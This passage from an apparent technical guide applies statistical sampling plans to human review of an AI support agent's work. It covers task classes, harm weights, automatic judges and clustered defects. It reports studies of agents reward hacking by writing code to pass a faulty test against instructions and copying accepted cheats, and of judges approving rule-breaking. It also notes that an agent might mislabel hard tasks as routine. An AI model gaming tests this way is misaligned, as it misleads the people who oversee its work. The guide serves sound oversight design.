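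Results can be even worse for a small class of tasks. If the agent always fails at one kind of task, which makes up 1 percent of the stream, and never errs on the rest, the overall defect rate is 1 percent. The reviewer then reads 15.5 percent of the stream, and 84.5 percent of the customers with that kind of request get a bad answer, even though the AOQ is only 0.84 percent.

### A plan for each kind

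If each kind has its own plan, with the same settings and its own count of clean tasks, then for routine tasks 0.995⁵⁰ is 0.778 and the AFI is 12.5 percent. For hard tasks, 0.8⁵⁰ is about 0.000014, so the reviewer reads nearly all of them. Over the whole stream, the reviewer reads 0.9 × 12.5 + 0.1 × 100, or 21.2 percent. Nearly all the defective tasks that go out are routine, and they make up 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.875, or 0.39 percent, of the stream.

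| Per 1,000 tasks | Routine | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Defective before review | 4.50 | 20.00 | 24.50 |
| Read, one plan | 250 | 28 | 277 |
| Released defective, one plan | 3.25 | 14.45 | 17.70 |
| Read, two plans | 112 | 100 | 212 |
| Released defective, two plans | 3.94 | 0.00 | 3.94 |

The reviewer reads about a quarter less, and the number of defective tasks that go out falls by more than three quarters. Customers with routine requests do slightly worse than before, because defective hard tasks no longer send the reviewer back to reading every task, including the routine ones. Each type of task also has its own AOQL of 2.16 percent.

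At the costs assumed earlier (10 dollars to review a task, 500 for a bad reply that goes out and 50 to correct one), a week costs about 12,000 dollars under one plan and about 5,100 under two. The mixed rate of 2.45 percent is so close to the break-even rate of 2.2 percent that a team looking only at the average would have little reason to choose between full review and none. A team that knew the rate for each kind of task, and knew that neither would ever change, would review every hard task and no routine ones, at a cost of 4,250 dollars a week. Using two plans costs about 850 dollars more than that but doesn't require knowing the rates.

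The saving is large because the break-even rate lies between the two classes. When both classes are on the same side of it, dividing the stream achieves little and can let more defects through. Suppose half the tasks have a defect rate of 6 percent and half have 14 percent, both high enough to warrant full review. Under one plan, the combined rate is 10 percent, the reviewer reads nearly everything, and the AOQ is 0.44 percent. Under two plans, the better half spends more time in the sampling phase, and the overall AOQ rises to 0.90 percent.

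### What dividing costs

A rare class takes a long time to clear full inspection. Hard tasks are a tenth of the stream, so 50 of them take about 500 tasks to arrive, or half a week, even if all 50 are free of defects. If 4 percent of hard tasks were defective, full inspection would last 167 hard tasks on average, or about 1,670 tasks of the stream. At the actual rate of 20 percent, it would last about 350,000 hard tasks, which would take 67 years at 100 a week. A class this bad should stay under full inspection, but a good class can also get stuck there if it is too small. A class with ten tasks a week needs five weeks to clear if it is flawless and about 17 if its defect rate is 4 percent. If the team rewrites the agent's instructions every month and restarts full inspection each time, that class never reaches the sampling phase.

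Each class also has to clear full inspection separately. For an agent with a 1 percent defect rate, full inspection lasts 65 tasks on average under one plan. With 20 classes, the total is 1,300 tasks, more than a week's work, after every change to the agent. Once the plans have settled, though, separating two classes with the same defect rate adds no reading, because they have the same AFI and the reviewer reads the same share of tasks as under one plan.

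A fault that affects every class at once is a more serious problem. Under one plan with a sampling fraction of 1 in 10, an average of nine defective tasks go out before the reviewer catches one. With ten classes in the sampling phase, the reviewer has to catch a defective task in each class separately, so the average total is 90. A simple safeguard is to return all the classes to full inspection if samples from two of them fail on the same day. For an agent with a 1 percent defect rate, this would cause a false alarm at most about once in 11 weeks, and after a general breakdown it would bring the number released closer to 20 than to 90. When a fault is confined to one class, dividing the stream doesn't increase the average number released, because each defective task still has a 1 in 10 chance of selection.

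Small classes can also use different settings. ASTM's table for an AOQL of 1.90 percent includes a clearance number of 15 with a sampling fraction of 1 in 2. The class with ten tasks a week could then clear in a week and a half instead of five weeks. Afterwards the reviewer would read half of its tasks, or only five a week.

### How far error rates vary

The rates in this example are invented, but real differences between kinds of task are often large. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7,156 pull requests from five coding agents, mostly from the first seven months of 2025. It included only closed requests that someone other than the creator had commented on. Maintainers merged 84.0 percent of routine chores and 82.1 percent of documentation changes, but only 66.1 percent of new features and 55.4 percent of performance improvements. For most kinds of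 task, the gap between agents was smaller than the gap between chores and performance improvements. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) also found higher acceptance for maintenance work than for features and bug fixes.

Pinna and colleagues acknowledge that acceptance is a rough measure of quality. Maintainers may be less strict about documentation, for example. For performance work, *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that monthly acceptance had stayed between 53 and 69 percent since May 2025, and that maintainers usually decided quickly and without giving a reason. One merged a 19-line fix four minutes after the request opened. These figures are good evidence that task types differ, but a team shouldn't use them as defect rates for its own agent.

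*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), a more recent test, placed agents in simulated organisations for a working day, with language models playing their colleagues. It graded the agents against explicit criteria, using 566 checks across 100 tasks. The eleven models passed 92.8 percent of the checks whose difficulty was technical. They passed 61.3 percent of those that tested discretion and fairness, such as keeping a colleague's confidence, and 76.3 percent of the other checks that depended on relationships with people. In one task, an agent playing a television programming director correctly rebuilt the schedule but offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it.

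Better models narrow this gap but do not close it. The three strongest configurations still failed 25.9 percent of the discretion checks and 3.9 percent of the technical ones. On the 36 checks about keeping confidences, a broad index of model capability was a poor predictor of which models would do well. These failure rates are probably higher than in ordinary work, because Barres and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed. But the pattern still suggests dividing a support agent's requests into those it can settle from its own instructions and those that involve a promise, private information or somebody else's approval.

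Task length also matters, but it is a weak basis for classes on its own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated set of measurements from an AI evaluation organisation, shows that agents succeed less often on tasks that take human experts longer. But among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. METR also expects the task lengths that agents can handle to differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work.

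Success also declines with task length in real use, but the length at which it falls to 50 percent varies widely. In the January edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) estimated this length for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours for business users and about 19 hours for users of the Claude.ai website. METR's benchmark gave two hours for the same model. In Anthropic's data, Claude judged whether each task had succeeded, and users can break up a long job or avoid requests they expect to fail. The schooling needed to understand a request made little difference, with success at 66 percent on college-level tasks and 70 percent on those below high-school level.

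The number of steps an agent takes is another candidate, and the system can count them before releasing the result. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) projects a success rate of 42 percent for tasks of eight steps and 24 percent for tasks of 100. These figures are extrapolated from a measured reliability per step, so a team would do better to count the steps and defects in its own records.

Differences between types also make a mixed defect rate hard to interpret. If the support agent's share of hard tasks rises from 10 to 15 percent, its overall defect rate rises from 2.45 to 3.43 percent, even though the agent is no worse at either kind of task. The mix did shift in the data that Pinna and colleagues analysed, where the share of Claude Code's requests that were features rose by 18.4 percentage points between the early and late periods, and the share that were documentation fell by 23.0 points.

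### Choosing the classes

A team should define the classes before it sees the verdicts that will set each class's level of review. Otherwise it will tend to give lighter review to tasks that happened to show few defects by chance. Suppose the agent has 20 kinds of task, all with a true defect rate of 2 percent, and the reviewer has read 50 of each. Each kind has a 36 percent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of showing no defects, so about seven of the 20 will look perfect. If the team groups those seven into a "safe" class and moves it straight to light sampling, it will be acting only on chance variation.

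Old records can still be used to suggest classes, as long as the classes are then tested on new tasks. CSP-1 provides that test, because each class starts under full inspection and has to produce a new clean run. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) include the same precaution in a method for deciding whether an agent is fit for deployment. They choose a review policy on one set of cases, freeze it, and then check on held-out cases whether it meets the required reliability.

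The rule that assigns a task to a class should use facts available before the verdict, such as the type of request, the tools it needs or the amount of money involved. Software other than the agent should apply the rule, because an agent that labels its own tasks could mark a hard one as routine, by mistake or on purpose.

The sorting doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. If it puts one hard task in ten into the routine class, that class has 910 tasks a week and a defect rate of 0.71 percent. The reviewer reads about 215 tasks a week across both classes, and between five and six defective tasks go out. That is more than the four released with perfect sorting but far fewer than the 18 released under a single plan.

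Two to five classes are probably enough for a stream of 1,000 tasks a week. A type of task should have its own class if its defect rate could plausibly fall on the opposite side of the break-even rate from the rest, and if it has enough tasks to clear well before the next change to the agent. Types that fail either test can share a general class. That class could include a rare type that always goes wrong, so the team should check which types produced its defects and split off any type that keeps recurring among them.

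### Weighting classes by harm

So far every defective task has cost the same 500 dollars. Suppose instead that releasing a wrong refund costs 2,000 dollars, releasing a faulty password reset costs 100, and fixing either one before release costs 50. The break-even rate is then 10/1,950, or 0.5 percent, for refunds and 10/50, or 20 percent, for resets. The team should review every refund if 1 percent of them are defective, but should not review resets even if 5 percent are.

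Under CSP-1, such weights belong in the settings of each class. Counting a wrong refund as 20 defects would change nothing, because a single defect already resets the clean run. The team can set a stricter AOQL for refunds instead. With a sampling fraction of 1 in 10, an AOQL of 0.5 percent needs a clearance number of 219, which would take more than two weeks to reach at 100 refunds a week. With a sampling fraction of 1 in 2, a clearance number of 55 gives the same limit, and a flawless agent would reach the sampling phase in about half a week. The reviewer would then read 50 refunds a week for 500 dollars, a quarter of the cost of one wrong refund.

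An average is still a poor measure of the worst losses. Alongside average reliability, Chatrath and colleagues allow a second limit, on either the chance of a severe loss or the average size of the worst losses. No clearance number can enforce such a limit, so refunds above a certain amount should need approval every time, as account deletions do.

### Raising the fraction for risky tasks

A score can divide the stream more finely than classes do, by estimating the risk of each task separately. The score might come from the agent's stated confidence or from an automatic judge, a second language model that grades the agent's output. If the score is well calibrated, the same cost rule applies, and the reviewer should read every task whose estimated chance of a defect is above the break-even rate.

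In an average week, 4.5 of the 900 routine tasks are defective. If a judge flags 5 percent of the tasks, and those 45 contain half the defects, the flagged tasks have a defect rate of 5 percent, well above break-even. Reading them costs 450 dollars and saves about 1,010. The other 855 have a defect rate of 0.26 percent and can stay in the sampling phase most of the time.

Confidence scores can be more useful for one agent than for another, even when the two are about equally accurate. Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 systems on 750 audits of medical records, and a clinician took over the cases where a system's confidence was low. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8 percent of cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5 percent. To qualify at a target of 76 percent, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2 percent of its cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6 percent. A team therefore has to test the score with its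 own agent and retest it when the agent changes.

Automatic judges can miss most failures when they don't have the written checks. Barres and colleagues asked five models to read completed workdays without the list of checks and say whether the agent had handled the day well. Four of the five objected to only 22 to 38 percent of the days that had failed. Among the lapses the models missed on checks that reviewers had rated fair, 39 percent were cases where the model described the act that broke the rule and approved of it. If a team read only the hard tasks flagged by a judge with a detection rate of 30 percent, it would still release 14 of the 20 defective ones, about as many as under the single plan for the whole stream. Judges did far better when they had the written checks. The one that graded the benchmark agreed with two human reviewers on 94.7 percent of 150 runs, and all eight of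 its errors were too lenient.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that every judge it tested either flagged too many correct runs or missed real failures. One way to guard against both errors is to put flagged tasks in their own class under CSP-1. If the judge flags many good tasks, the class will soon qualify for sampling, and the reviewer will read only a fraction of it. Unflagged tasks stay under their ordinary plan, so the reviewer still reads at least one in ten of them. The judge can therefore raise the chance that a person reads a task, but can't lower it below the usual sampling fraction.

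Reviewers can also use simple signals, without a judge, to choose what to read. In *Signals*, Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026), of the cloud company DigitalOcean, compared three ways of picking 100 records of customer-service conversations from a benchmark. They picked one set at random, one from conversations with at least ten user messages, and one using automatic signals, such as a customer rephrasing a request or an agent repeating a failed action. Three experts who didn't know how each record had been picked judged whether it would help a developer improve the agent.

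| Selection method | Useful to a developer | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 54% | 37% |
| At least ten user messages | 74% | 70% |
| Signals | 82% | 52% |

Signals produced the most useful records, although their lead over the length filter could be due to chance. The last column matters more to a reviewer who must stop defective work, and the crude length filter did best there. Chen and colleagues were looking for material to improve agents, and a record can be useful for that without containing a defect. Their signals also miss answers that are fluent, uneventful and wrong, which an agent might send to a customer without anyone complaining.

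### Keeping a random sample

The same table shows why targeted selection can't replace a random sample. A team that read only long conversations would conclude that 70 percent of the agent's runs fail, whereas the random sample gives 37 percent. Reading more long conversations would not correct the error. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* that a simple average of selectively audited cases can stay wrong even if the number of audits grows without limit, because whatever makes a case worth auditing may also predict its result.

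The remedy is to weight each verdict by one over the probability that the reviewer would read that task. Over four weeks, the support agent completes 3,600 routine tasks. Suppose the reviewer reads all 180 that the judge flags and finds nine defective, then reads a random 342 of the other 3,420 and finds one more. The simple average is 10/522, or 1.9 percent. With weights, the nine defects among the flagged tasks count once each, and the other defect counts ten times because the reviewer had a 1 in 10 chance of reading that task. The weighted estimate is 19/3,600, or 0.53 percent, close to the true 0.5 percent. This works only if the system records the probability for every task and no group of tasks has a probability of zero.

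For estimating quality, unequal review rates can be much more efficient than a single rate. Ao and colleagues studied how to choose the best of several service set-ups when an automatic judge scores every case and people audit some of them. Let *g* be the average squared gap between the judge's score and the human verdict for a given sort of case. They proved that the best audit probability is proportional to √*g*, and that auditing every case at the same rate can be arbitrarily less efficient. For the same accuracy, uniform auditing needs

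mean of *g* / (mean of √*g*)²

times as many audits. If the judge is wrong in only a small share *w* of cases, all of a recognisable sort, and nearly perfect elsewhere, this ratio approaches 1/*w* (as long as the best probabilities stay below one). It therefore has no upper limit as *w* shrinks, which is what "arbitrarily" means here.

The gain is smaller in ordinary cases. Suppose the support team's judge passes everything, so *g* equals the defect rate, 0.005 for routine tasks and 0.20 for hard ones. The ratio is then about 2.1. If the reviewer has time for 100 tasks a week, the best estimate comes from reading about 41 hard tasks and 59 routine ones, whereas a uniform sample would have about 10 hard and 90 routine. This result agrees well with the simulations by Ao and colleagues, in which the better allocation cut total cost by 48 to 50 percent.

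Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, found much smaller savings. When a judge's scores explained 80 percent of the variation in human ratings for one group of cases and 10 percent for another, using different review rates for the two groups saved at most 12.9 percent of the human reviews. When the figures were 60 and 30 percent, the saving was just over 2 percent. The two results are compatible, because the ratio above gives savings of about 11 and 2 percent in these cases for two groups of equal size. Different review rates are worthwhile only where the judge is far less reliable on some tasks than on others.

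A new team won't know where that is. As *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out, the ideal allocation depends on which outputs are correct, which nobody knows before the audit. Reviewing each group in proportion to its size is a reasonable start, and the team can adjust the rates as verdicts accumulate. However, these rates are the best for estimating quality. For stopping defects, the cost rule still applies, and the reviewer should read all of the hard tasks.

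Reviewers also need a random sample to find faults that nobody has thought to look for. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, advise keeping some randomly chosen records in every batch. They note that a classifier favours the kinds of problems it can already detect, and that user feedback misses problems users don't report. Suppose a new fault spoils five of the support agent's tasks a week without setting off any signal, so that a reviewer who reads only flagged tasks never sees it. Reading a random tenth of the other tasks as well would give the reviewer an 88 percent chance of catching at least one case within four weeks. Under CSP-1, that catch would return the whole class to full inspection.

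## Allowing for defects that come in clusters

Giving each type of task its own plan removes one cause of clustering, tasks of the same type arriving in blocks. Defects can still cluster within a type. If the support agent misreads the rule for partial refunds, it will probably get the next partial refund wrong too. A clean run of 50 may be only the gap between two clusters of defects, and Dodge's formulas, which are derived for independent defects, will give inaccurate results for the plan.

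### Why an agent's defects come together

Faults in shared equipment are one cause of clustered defects. In August 2025 a bug sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer inputs. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the bug affected about 0.8 percent of requests at first and 16 percent in the worst hour. The routing was "sticky", so once the wrong server had handled a request, follow-ups were likely to go to the same server. Some users therefore had a long series of poor responses while others had none.

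An agent can also repeat a mistake stored in its memory. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes how an agent stores flawed work, later retrieves it as an example, and then stores the new flawed result. Even correct experience can cause errors once it is out of date. In tests for *Experience Rot* (2026), agents succeeded at the final task 46 percent of the time when the conversation contained one outdated earlier task, and 26 percent of the time when it contained ten. Agents with valid experience succeeded at least 97 percent of the time. A support agent that has issued many refunds under an old policy may therefore be slower to adopt a new one.

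Most measurements of dependent errors concern the steps within a single task. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* reports that in software work, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0 percent of the time after a correct step and 40.4 percent after a wrong one. For agents operating computers, the figures were 5.3 and 58.1 percent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that harder tasks may explain part of such gaps because they produce more errors at every step.

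Experiments show that the errors themselves also make later failure more likely. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) reports that inserting two failed actions into the histories of agents doing simulated household tasks lowered their success rate by about 6 percentage points, while deleting two raised it by 14 to 20. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models kept going longer when they could see only their most recent turns. The effect may be weaker in models that reason before answering. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), summarising that earlier work, notes that the models' tendency to repeat their own errors disappeared in thinking mode.

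These results apply directly to the stream when the unit is a single action, but when it is a whole task they help explain only why that task fails, not whether the next one will. The closest measurement along a stream of tasks comes from Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 long series of reasoning and coding questions, each series in one continuous conversation. They compared a statistical model that treats outcomes as independent with one in which performance moves between hidden good and bad states.

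Hidden states improved predictions slightly in two of the four cases, Claude's reasoning and GPT-5.2's coding. With hidden states, the later results were about 1.2 and 1.3 times as likely as under independence. In the fitted model for Claude's reasoning, the worst state had a success rate of 16 percent and lasted about 16 questions on average. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues caution that their artificial question series are not direct evidence about real use. The result is a reason to test a stream for clustering, but a support team couldn't use these figures for its own stream.

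### When agents copy one another

Agents that can read each other's work can spread defects. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six frontier models. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that a correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test and told the agent to abort and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test by writing such code.

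Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7 percent of the time when working alone. In some experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions that showed which ones an automatic check had accepted. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94 percent of agents cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. The effect varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

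Rejecting the cheats didn't stop later agents from copying them. Vaid had an AI reviewer judge 172 cheats, and it approved only one. The next agents saw the cheats in the record, nearly all labelled as rejected, and 59 of these 172 agents still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 percent copied one that the system had already accepted.

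In another experiment, Vaid placed one permanent cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the code of six neighbours. The share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. These figures measure the spread of cheating between agents, so a reviewer can't use them to estimate how likely a defective task is to follow another in a queue.

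Another of Vaid's experiments is closer to a stream. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, and 70 percent of them cheated again. The figure was 32 percent for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39 percent versus 32 percent.

This matters for CSP-1 because the sampling phase releases an average of nine defective tasks for each one the reviewer catches. If the agent's copies can look up closed tickets, all nine become examples of accepted work. Removing the labels is not enough, since most agents in Vaid's tests still copied a cheat that had no label. A team should keep both unread and rejected work out of any record its agents learn from, though Vaid didn't test whether removal stops the spread.

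*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer to the same question. This overlap is larger between more accurate models and between models from the same developer. It matters when a team chooses an automatic judge, but it gives no information about the order of defects in a stream.

### A chain with two states

The standard model of clustered defects is a two-state Markov chain, in which the chance that a unit is defective depends only on whether the previous unit was. A good unit is followed by a defective one with probability *a*, and a defective unit by a good one with probability *b*. On average, a cluster contains 1/*b* defective units, and the run of good units between clusters contains 1/*a*. The long-run defect rate is *p* = *a*/(*a* + *b*), and the serial correlation is 1 − *a* − *b*. Sampath Kumar gives the example of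 glass bottles made in a single mould, where good and defective bottles come in runs.

Full inspection begins just after a defective unit. From there, the reviewer needs 1/*b* units on average to reach a clean one, which is the first of the run. The run needs *i* − 1 more clean units, each with probability 1 − *a*, so it succeeds with probability

*s* = (1 − *a*)ⁱ⁻¹.

(Here *s* is a probability, not the cost of releasing a defective unit.) Whether or not the run succeeds, the attempt takes another 1 + (1 − *a*) + … + (1 − *a*)ⁱ⁻² units on average, which adds up to (1 − *s*)/*a*. With probability 1 − *s*, it ends in a defective unit and the reviewer starts again. The mean length of full inspection is therefore

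*u* = 1/*b* + (1 − *s*)/*a* + (1 − *s*)*u*, or *u* = [1/*b* + (1 − *s*)/*a*] / *s*.

The sampling phase begins just after a clean unit, so the first defective unit arrives after 1/*a* units on average. If the reviewer selects each unit by chance with probability *f*, it takes 1/*f* defective units on average before one is selected. That adds 1/*f* − 1 gaps between one defective unit and the next. These gaps average 1/*p* units, because a share *p* of all units is defective. So

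*v* = 1/*a* + (1/*f* − 1)/*p*.

As before, the AOQ is (1/*f* − 1)/(*u* + *v*) and the AFI is (*u* + *fv*)/(*u* + *v*). If *a* = *p* and *b* = 1 − *p*, defects are independent and the formulas reduce to Dodge's.

### The support agent with clusters of five

Suppose the support agent's defective tasks come in clusters of five on average, so *b* is 0.2. At a defect rate of 10 percent, *a* is 0.0222 and the good stretches average 45 tasks. With a clearance number of 50, *s* is 0.332. Full inspection lasts 105 tasks on average and the sampling phase lasts 135, so the AOQ is 9/240, or 3.7 percent. The table compares this plan's performance with and without clusters.

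| Defect rate | AFI, independent | AFI, clusters | AOQ, independent | AOQ, clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.5% | 13.5% | 0.84% | 0.62% |
| 2% | 23.4% | 17.2% | 1.53% | 1.19% |
| 4% | 46.1% | 24.9% | 2.16% | 2.18% |
| 6% | 71.0% | 32.9% | 1.74% | 2.94% |
| 10% | 95.6% | 49.5% | 0.44% | 3.74% |
| 20% | almost 100% | 83.5% | under 0.01% | 2.54% |

Clustering raises the worst AOQ from about 2.2 to about 3.8 percent, and the worst case occurs at a defect rate of 11.5 percent instead of 4.1. A bad agent can also get through full inspection by luck more easily. At a 10 percent defect rate, after one clean task, the next 49 are also clean about a third of the time, compared with 0.6 percent if defects were independent. A run of 50 clean tasks is about as likely with clustering as a run of 11 is without it.

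Clusters help when the agent is good, though. At a defect rate of 1 percent, the reviewer reads fewer tasks and lets fewer defective ones through. Each failed sample starts full inspection in the middle of a cluster, so the reviewer catches the rest of it. A team that has only seen its agent perform well could easily conclude that the plan works better than Dodge promised.

At the costs assumed earlier, an agent with a 10 percent defect rate costs about 26,800 dollars per 1,000 tasks if defects are clustered and 16,550 if they are not. If the agent spends half its time at a 1 percent defect rate and half at 10 percent, the average with clusters is about 15,700 dollars. Reading everything costs 12,750 dollars, so clustering makes CSP-1 more expensive than full review instead of cheaper.

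### How the sample is drawn

Older work on factory production supports the direction of these results. *Continuous sampling plans for markov‐dependent production processes* (Sampath Kumar and Rajarshi, 1987) proved that positive serial correlation raises the AOQL of CSP-1, CSP-2 and a multi-level plan, and that negative correlation lowers it. The paper also found that a small correlation makes little difference when both the clearance number and the sampling interval are small, but a significant difference when both are large.

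Sampath Kumar and Shanmugasundaram (1991), in *Renewal Theory Applications to Continuous Inspection of Markovian Production Processes*, gave a different account of the clearance number. They considered the plans robust when it is large and the interval small. Both papers nevertheless point to sparse sampling as a source of trouble. The formulas above show how much it matters for five pairs of settings from ASTM's table, all with an AOQL near 1.9 percent when defects are independent:

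| Sampling fraction | Clearance number | AOQL, independent | AOQL, clusters of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 15 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 1/5 | 38 | 1.8% | 2.7% |
| 1/10 | 57 | 1.9% | 3.4% |
| 1/25 | 86 | 1.9% | 4.2% |
| 1/100 | 135 | 1.9% | 5.2% |

The pairs that save the most reading on a good agent also degrade the most when defects cluster. A reviewer who samples half of the tasks usually catches a cluster before it ends, while one who samples 1 in 100 usually misses it. If a team suspects clustering but can't measure it, a higher sampling fraction is safer.

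The figures in this table assume that the reviewer selects each task by chance. Taking every *n*th task works better against clusters. The samples are then at fixed distances, and in Sampath Kumar's formula the mean length of the sampling phase is

*v* = *n* / (*p*[1 − (1 − *a* − *b*)ⁿ]).

For the support agent at a defect rate of 10 percent, checking every tenth task instead of choosing tasks at random shortens the sampling phase from 135 tasks to 109. An average of 6.4 defective tasks go out before each catch, down from nine, and the AOQ falls from 3.7 percent to 3.0 percent. Evenly spaced samples hit a cluster of exactly five tasks 50 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for random samples, because some random samples fall close together.

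The published tables for CSP-1 use this fixed interval, so they understate the effect of clusters when units are selected at random. For a clearance number of 43 and every seventh unit sampled, Sampath Kumar and Shanmugasundaram list an AOQL of 2.04 percent for independent defects and 2.42 percent for a serial correlation of 0.74. Combining the fixed-interval formula with the one for full inspection gives the same 2.42 percent. With random selection, the same settings give an AOQL of about 3.2 percent.

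The default recommended earlier is to pick one task at random from each block of ten. Sampath Kumar and Shanmugasundaram considered this method mathematically intractable, but a computer can work through the blocks numerically. With this method, the support agent's AOQ is 3.1 percent at a defect rate of 10 percent. It therefore handles clusters almost as well as a fixed interval, while keeping the next sample unpredictable.

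When defects cluster, a long-run limit is an even poorer guide to quality over short runs. *The average outgoing quality of CSP's for Markov-dependent production processes* (1989) reports significant differences between short-run quality and the long-run limit. The number of defects also varies more from week to week. If 10 percent of the support agent's tasks are defective, the weekly number of defective tasks before review has a standard deviation of about 9 when defects are independent and about 27 when they come in clusters of five.

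### Checking for clusters

The clusters of five above are an assumption, so a team needs figures from its own stream. Sampath Kumar recommends testing for independence before choosing a plan. The data should come from full inspection, because the sampling phase rarely covers two neighbouring tasks. The share of good tasks followed by a defective one estimates *a*, and the share of defective tasks followed by a good one estimates *b*.

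Strong clustering is easy to see. Among 1,000 consecutive tasks with 40 defects, independence would produce one or two neighbouring pairs of defective tasks, while clusters of five would produce about 32. Weak clustering takes longer to detect but does less damage. Early on, a team may have only eight or ten defects to examine, but finding four of them in consecutive tasks still strongly suggests clustering.

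The test can miss clusters if it is run on items in the wrong order. When 20 copies of an agent feed one queue, a mistake that one copy keeps repeating may appear only at every twentieth position. The team should therefore run the test on the release queue, whose order determines how the plan performs. It should also run the test on the separate sequence of work for each copy, customer, tool and version of the instructions, which helps find the cause.

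### Making a clean run harder to get

The simplest remedy is a longer clearance run. With clusters of five and a sampling fraction of 1 in 10, the clearance number has to rise from 50 to 93 to bring the AOQL back to 2.16 percent. At a defect rate of 1 percent, the reviewer then reads about 164 tasks a week instead of 135. This increase is modest, but a clearance number of 93 is no longer enough if the clusters grow to ten tasks.

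Another remedy is to spread the run over more sessions. A session is a stretch of work in which the agent keeps the same conversation history. Suppose each session covers 20 tasks, and in one session out of ten the agent misreads an instruction and gets every task wrong, so its defect rate is 10 percent. If the agent works alone, 50 tasks in a row come from three or four sessions and are all clean about 70 percent of the time. If 20 copies take turns adding tasks to the queue, the 50 tasks come from 21 or 22 sessions and are all clean about 10 percent of the time. If each of the 50 tasks came from a different session, they would all be clean only 0.5 percent of the time, the same as if defects were independent.

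A team with parallel agents gets much of this benefit without extra reading. A team with one agent can require the clean run to include tasks from, say, ten sessions. *Sequential and systematic sampling plans for the Markov‐dependent production process* (Vellaisamy and Sankar, 2001) examines the effect of spreading out reviews in factory inspection. It shows that ordinary sequential plans need large samples when serial correlation is high, and that spaced samples can be much smaller but make the inspector wait for a longer production run before reaching a decision.

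Under CSP-1, the reviewer reads everything until the clean run is complete, so requiring a longer run adds review work. If the support agent's clean run had to extend over a full day of 200 tasks, the AFI at a defect rate of 1 percent would rise from 13.5 to at least 21 percent. The extra review is worthwhile if the usual faults last for hours, such as an overloaded tool that fails every afternoon, but not if they end with the session.

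Breaking up the cluster can take less work. When a sample fails, the team can close the session and let the agent start a new one, so that its recent mistakes are no longer in its context. Vaid's comparison of continuing and fresh agents suggests that this would remove much of the carry-over. A restart won't fix a faulty tool, a wrong line in the instructions or an outdated memory file. *Experience Rot* found that outdated memory files cause failures in new sessions too.

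### Reviewing the block around a failed sample

When a sampled task is defective, the tasks near it are likely to be defective too. If defects come in clusters of five, the task just before a defective one is also defective 80 percent of the time, far above the break-even rate of 2.2 percent. CSP-1 requires the reviewer to read the tasks after a failed sample, but not the ones before it.

Derman and colleagues addressed this in 1959 with two plans that divide the sampling phase into blocks and draw one unit at random from each. If that unit is defective, the inspector discards the rest of its block under CSP-4, or checks the rest and replaces any defective units under CSP-5. Under both plans, full inspection then resumes with the next block. Derman and colleagues also calculated limits for both plans without assuming statistical control.

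For agent work, CSP-5 is usually the better of the two. If nine drafts are discarded, nine customers still need an answer, even though discarding the drafts costs very little compared with scrapping nine machine parts. An agent that reruns the same tasks with the same faulty instructions will probably make the same mistakes. CSP-4 makes sense if the team has found and fixed the cause, or if a different system or a person can redo the block.

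When defects come in clusters of five, about four of the nine defective tasks that would otherwise go out are in the same block as the failed sample. At a defect rate of 10 percent and with a clearance number of 50, CSP-5 has an AOQ of 2.1 percent, compared with 3.1 percent for CSP-1 with the same sampling method. The reviewer reads 56 percent of the tasks under CSP-5 and 54 percent under CSP-1. If defects were independent, checking the block would achieve little, since at a defect rate of 1 percent the other nine tasks would contain another defect less than a tenth of the time.

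The plan delays replies because the system must hold each block of ten until the reviewer has judged its sample. At 25 tasks an hour, a block takes 24 minutes to fill, and the first reply in it waits longest. This delay is no problem for email support, but it is too long for live chat.

The next table compares the remedies for an agent that spends half its time at a defect rate of 1 percent and half at 10 percent, with clusters of five at both rates. It leaves out any loss in performance when the agent changes from one rate to the other.

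| Plan (sampling 1 in 10) | Clearance number | Tasks read per 1,000 at 1% | Tasks read per 1,000 at 10% | Defective tasks released per 1,000 at 10% | Average cost per 1,000 tasks (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
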